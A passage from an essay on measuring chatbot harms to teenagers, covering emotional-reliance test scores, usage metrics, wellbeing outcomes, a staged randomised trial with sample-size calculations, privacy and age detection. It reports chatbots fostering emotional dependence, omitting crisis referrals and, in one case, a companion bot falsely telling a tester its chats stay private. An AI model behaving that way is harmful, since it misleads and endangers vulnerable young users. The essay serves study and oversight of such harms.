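| OpenAI | Acceptable replies on emotional reliance, under-18 test: 92.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026); higher for GPT-6 Astra in September | GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest failure rate without the teen-aware prompt, 14.0% (Mock and colleagues) |
| Anthropic | Doesn't allow under-18s; no score found for minors' emotional reliance | Claude Sonnet 5 in the lower-harm group (*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*) |
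| Google | No comparable score found | Highest failure rates: Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.4% without the prompt; Gemini 3.6 Flash, 43.6% with it (Mock and colleagues) |
| Meta | No comparable score found | Muse Spark 1.3 had the lowest failure rate with the prompt, 7.5% (Mock and colleagues) |
| Character.AI | Withdrew open-ended chat from under-18s in 2025; no comparable score found | 35.7% of replies harmful (Juneja and Lomidze) |

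The outside results compare models more than products, because Mock and colleagues tested the chatbots through developer APIs, which can lack the protections built into an app. An Anthropic model also did the grading, though the team chose it because it agreed with clinicians slightly more often than an OpenAI model did.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced this measure, which tests whether the model avoids producing content that breaks the company's rules on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT. The 92.1% score means that, in conversations OpenAI chose for their difficulty, about 8% of replies broke the stricter rules for teenagers. The previous model scored 93.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports improvement in all six under-18 categories, with the largest gains in eating disorders and age-restricted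 goods and activities. OpenAI warns that none of these scores estimates how often such replies occur in ordinary use.

In a separate test, simulated users whose age was not specified tried to get GPT-5.6 Sol to encourage emotional reliance, and 96.1% of its messages were acceptable. If failures were independent, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 55% chance of including at least one unacceptable reply (1 − 0.961²⁰). The real chance is probably lower because failures tend to cluster in the same conversations, but a company could publish the actual share of conversations with any failure.

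OpenAI's scores also mainly count what ChatGPT does wrong, so they can miss cases where it fails a teenager by leaving something out. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, used more than 4,000 prompts to test ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched its version for teenagers in August 2026. It found that ChatGPT for Teens refused explicit sexual role-play, as promised, but gave no crisis referral in more than a quarter of the cases that called for one. It also still talked like a friend when teenagers treated it like a person. On OpenAI's own under-18 test for self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.7%. Both results could be accurate, because a kind reply that never mentions a helpline may not break any rule.

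OpenAI disputes the assessment and says the testing didn't reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). The institute also claims that some protections got worse with the new teen mode, but a change of models could have caused some of the difference. The institute ran its earlier tests in July and early August, and OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default models on 6 August, before launching the teen version on the 18th. The assessment is therefore better evidence of the protections teenagers had in the autumn than of the teen mode's effect on them.

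### Patterns of use

Companies already count minutes and return visits. Total time alone is a poor measure of harm because it combines homework help with conversations about heartbreak, and because an average can hide the few users who are in trouble. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 teenagers cut their daily use from 18 minutes to 15 because a new version answers homework questions faster, while the other ten go from two hours to three hours and 20 minutes. The new version looks healthier by average use, which falls from 19 minutes to about 17.

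Developers should therefore publish how much the most active 1% of teenage users use the chatbot, along with three more specific measures. None of these is established practice for chatbots, and the details below are inferences from the evidence on dependence.

Late-night use is the easiest to count. The useful figure is the share of teenagers who chat between, say, midnight and 5 a.m. on at least three school nights in a week, since a single late night means little. To count these nights correctly, the company needs each teenager's local time and school holidays.

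Failed attempts to stop using the app are a more direct sign of dependence. A company could let teenagers set their own daily limit and record how often they override it, or count those who delete the app and reinstall it within a week. Some will have changed their minds for good reasons, so the app could help identify them by asking a short question on reinstalling, such as "Did you mean to stay away for longer?" Namvarpour and colleagues argue that companion apps should support "healthy disengagement", and these counts would show whether teenagers who want to leave can do so.

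The third measure is the share of conversations in which the chatbot points a teenager towards other people. It should cover only conversations about personal problems, since homework questions don't call for such a suggestion. A company could easily inflate the measure by adding "talk to a trusted adult" to every reply, which teenagers would soon learn to skip. To guard against that, the app could occasionally ask teenagers a few days later whether they had talked to anyone.

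A company can estimate how common a problem is among its users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.07% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Diel and colleagues note that OpenAI's figures come from its own classifiers and that nobody outside the company has verified them. Similar estimates for teenagers' late-night use and emotional reliance would be valuable, especially if outsiders could check them.

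### Outcomes in teenagers' lives

Neugnot-Cerioli consulted specialists in child development, who thought of wellbeing largely as a set of abilities, including tolerating frustration, learning from other people's honest reactions and thinking independently. Product teams, however, told her they needed numerical measures with clear limits.

The table proposes some measures. "Established" means that researchers already use the method with adolescents or adults, and "recommended" means that experts have proposed it for chatbots. The warning signs are all inferences, and developers should settle the thresholds with clinicians before the trial begins.

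| Outcome | Instrument | Timing | Warning sign | Basis for the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-person contact | Daily phone questions for a week about whom they saw and for how long | Before the trial, then at 1, 3 and 6 months | Falls by 0.10 SD or more against the comparison group | Established |
| Friendship quality | Questionnaire for the teenager, with a matching one for a close friend | Before, 3 and 6 months | The friend reports less confiding or more unresolved quarrels | Questionnaires established; using the friend's answers this way is an inference |
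| Loneliness | A short scale validated for adolescents, plus single questions by phone | Scale before, 1, 3 and 6 months; phone questions for a week each time | Rises by 0.10 SD or more, even if it falls right after each chat | Scale established; frequent phone questions recommended |
| Help-seeking from people | "Whom did you tell about the last thing that upset you?", and whether they receive professional care | Before, then monthly | Fewer name a person, or more put off treatment | Recording treatment recommended; the question is an inference |
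| Sleep | Sleep diary or wrist tracker on school nights | One week before, then at 1, 3 and 6 months | 15 minutes less sleep a night than the comparison group | Established |
| Control over use | Ask who wants to cut down, then compare a week's attempt with the app's logs | 3 and 6 months | More try and fail than with the comparison version | Inference |
| Distress on withdrawal | Daily mood questions during a planned break of several days | After 3 months, with a person on call | Distress that persists or grows during the break, or any new suicidal thoughts | Established in adults; an inference for minors |

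The friend's answers matter because a teenager who now expects constant agreement may not notice that the friendship has changed. Parents' answers are less useful for some of these outcomes because, as Berkane and colleagues point out, seeking emotional support from a chatbot leaves few traces outside the chat. A mother may know that her son was up at two in the morning but not that he no longer confides in his brother.

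Attachment alone can make teenagers distressed when they stop using a companion. Developers should therefore report how many of the distressed teenagers also tried and failed to cut down and lost sleep or friendships, instead of combining these measures into one score.

### A staged trial

Drug companies test a new medicine on a few people before giving it to thousands, and a developer could do the same with a chatbot. The following design is an inference from that practice and from the trials in adults.

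1. Simulated users test the chatbot, and the developer fixes the failures before any teenager sees it.
2. About 60 older teenagers who already use chatbots for company try it for two weeks, with a clinician on call. Even if none of them comes to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as 5%, so this stage can catch only common problems.
3. A larger group takes part in a six-month randomised trial.
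4. The company releases the chatbot to a random tenth of eligible teenagers and goes on measuring before it releases it to the rest.

Teenagers and their parents both have to consent at every stage, and the company should tell them on the consent form what it records and when a researcher would read a chat. Teenagers should be able to leave the trial easily and without losing access to support.

The six-month trial would again recruit only teenagers who already use chatbots for company. Half would use the new version, and half would use either their current version or a less relational one. This comparison can show whether the new version is worse than the other, but not whether both are harmful, so some trials should also include a group who take a supervised break from using chatbots for company.

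**Sample size.** The number of people needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. An effect of 0.10 SD is a sensible target, since it is about the size of the change in loneliness when adults gave up AI for two weeks. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people, where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. With *d* at 0.10, n is about 1,570. If the researchers measure loneliness before the trial and that score has a correlation of 0.7 with the final one, they can predict 49% of the variation in final scores (0.7²). Only the other 51% gets in the way, so they need about 800 people per group. If 30% of participants are likely to drop out, they should recruit about 1,140 per group.

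A trial with 800 people per group is large enough to detect an average effect but not every kind of harm. Suppose the new version raises the share of teenagers who become dependent from 2% to 3%. Detecting that increase would take about 3,800 people per group, so the smaller trial would probably miss it. If a million teenagers then used the chatbot, an extra 10,000 would become dependent. This is one reason to continue measuring during a gradual release.

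**Vulnerable subgroups.** An average can also hide opposite effects in different users. If a chatbot makes the loneliest fifth of its users 0.30 SD lonelier and everyone else 0.05 SD less lonely, average loneliness rises by only 0.02 SD. Before the trial starts, developers should name the subgroups they will report, such as teenagers who are very lonely, have harmed themselves or have nobody to confide in. Detecting an effect of 0.10 SD within a fifth of the participants would take about 4,000 people per group, or fewer if researchers recruit a higher proportion of vulnerable teenagers.

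Researchers should publish the rules for stopping the trial early before it begins. Without them, a company might explain away a bad month, or its critics might seize on one. Checking the data repeatedly also makes false alarms more likely. If researchers check one outcome five times and treat *p* below 0.05 as a warning each time, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. They can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check.

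Requiring strong statistical evidence before halting a trial makes sense for a small rise in loneliness but not for a suicide attempt. An independent board should examine any serious event at once and be able to halt the trial even if there are too few events for a statistical test. The board's members shouldn't depend on the company for their income.

Independent researchers should hold the data, run the main analysis and publish the result whatever it is, because the company has an interest in a favourable analysis. They also need the behaviour scores of the version tested, so that they can check whether chatbots that do better in simulated conversations leave teenagers with more sleep and better friendships. Until someone does this, a score of 92% on emotional reliance can't be translated into any effect on a teenager's life.

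### Cost and privacy

Paying 2,280 participants $300 each would cost $684,000, and clinicians, researchers and data security could raise the total to several times that. A company like OpenAI, which claims more than a billion weekly users, can afford this, but it might bankrupt a small developer. Small developers could share the cost of a trial that compares several apps, or sell only to adults until they have evidence. Simulated tests are much cheaper, so no developer has a good reason to skip them.

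Privacy is the more serious objection. Character.AI's developer filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, as KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* reports, and put its users' conversations up for sale. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) describes an opening bid of $10 million. State attorneys general, who tried to block the sale, say the data includes chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors. One of the app's chatbots, posing as a therapist, told a tester that "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*).

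A safety trial would add to this danger if it collected more intimate chats for a company to keep. Most of the measures above don't require collecting chats. The app can count late nights and overridden limits on the teenager's own phone and send only the totals. Software on the phone could also count how often the chatbot mentions other people, without sending the words. A university or hospital, not the company, should hold the questionnaire answers, under a contract that keeps them out of any sale and sets a date for deleting them. When research needs transcripts, the teenagers should choose which chats to donate.

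### When a company doesn't know who is a teenager

All of these protections depend on knowing a user's age. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that ChatGPT switches to its teen version when the age on the account, a verified age or an automated prediction indicates that the user is under 18, and that OpenAI acknowledges its automated systems make mistakes. The prediction uses signals such as the topics and times of a user's chats. When the Youth AI Safety Institute registered test accounts as adults, none of them switched to the teen version, even after the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

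Mistaking minors for adults, or adults for minors, distorts the measurements. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and that the system identifies 80 of them but also treats 45 of the 900 adults as minors. Twenty teenagers would then use the adult version undetected, and 36% of the 125 people in the teen version would be adults. If the chatbot made teenagers 0.10 SD lonelier and had no effect on adults, a study of everyone in the teen version would find an effect of only 0.064 SD.

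The 20 unseen teenagers are the bigger worry, since some of them will have given a false age to avoid the restrictions. They may get responses like those in SAFE-Teen without the teen-aware prompt, where more than half of the results on emotional dependence were failures. A developer should therefore run the teenage tests on its adult version too, and reduce the behaviour most likely to foster dependence in all users. This would limit adults' freedom to choose a clingy companion, but those who want one could verify their age. In a trial, researchers can confirm ages through parents or schools, so wrong ages are mainly a problem for measurement after release.

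### Models that change after testing

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in May and June 2026 and replaced it in August. A six-month trial that began in May would have finished after the model it was testing had been replaced.

Trials are still useful even if the chatbot is later updated, but the developer should check whether each update changes how it relates to teenagers. The developer can rerun the simulated tests on every update, which takes days, and hold the update back if its score on emotional dependence worsens by more than a preset limit. It can also keep a small random group of consenting teenagers on the earlier version for a few months and compare their sleep and friendships with those of teenagers using the new one.

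Some changes to a chatbot call for a new trial even if its test scores stay the same. A chatbot that remembers last year's breakup, speaks in a warm voice or sends the first message of the day may affect a lonely 14-year-old differently from one that does none of these things.
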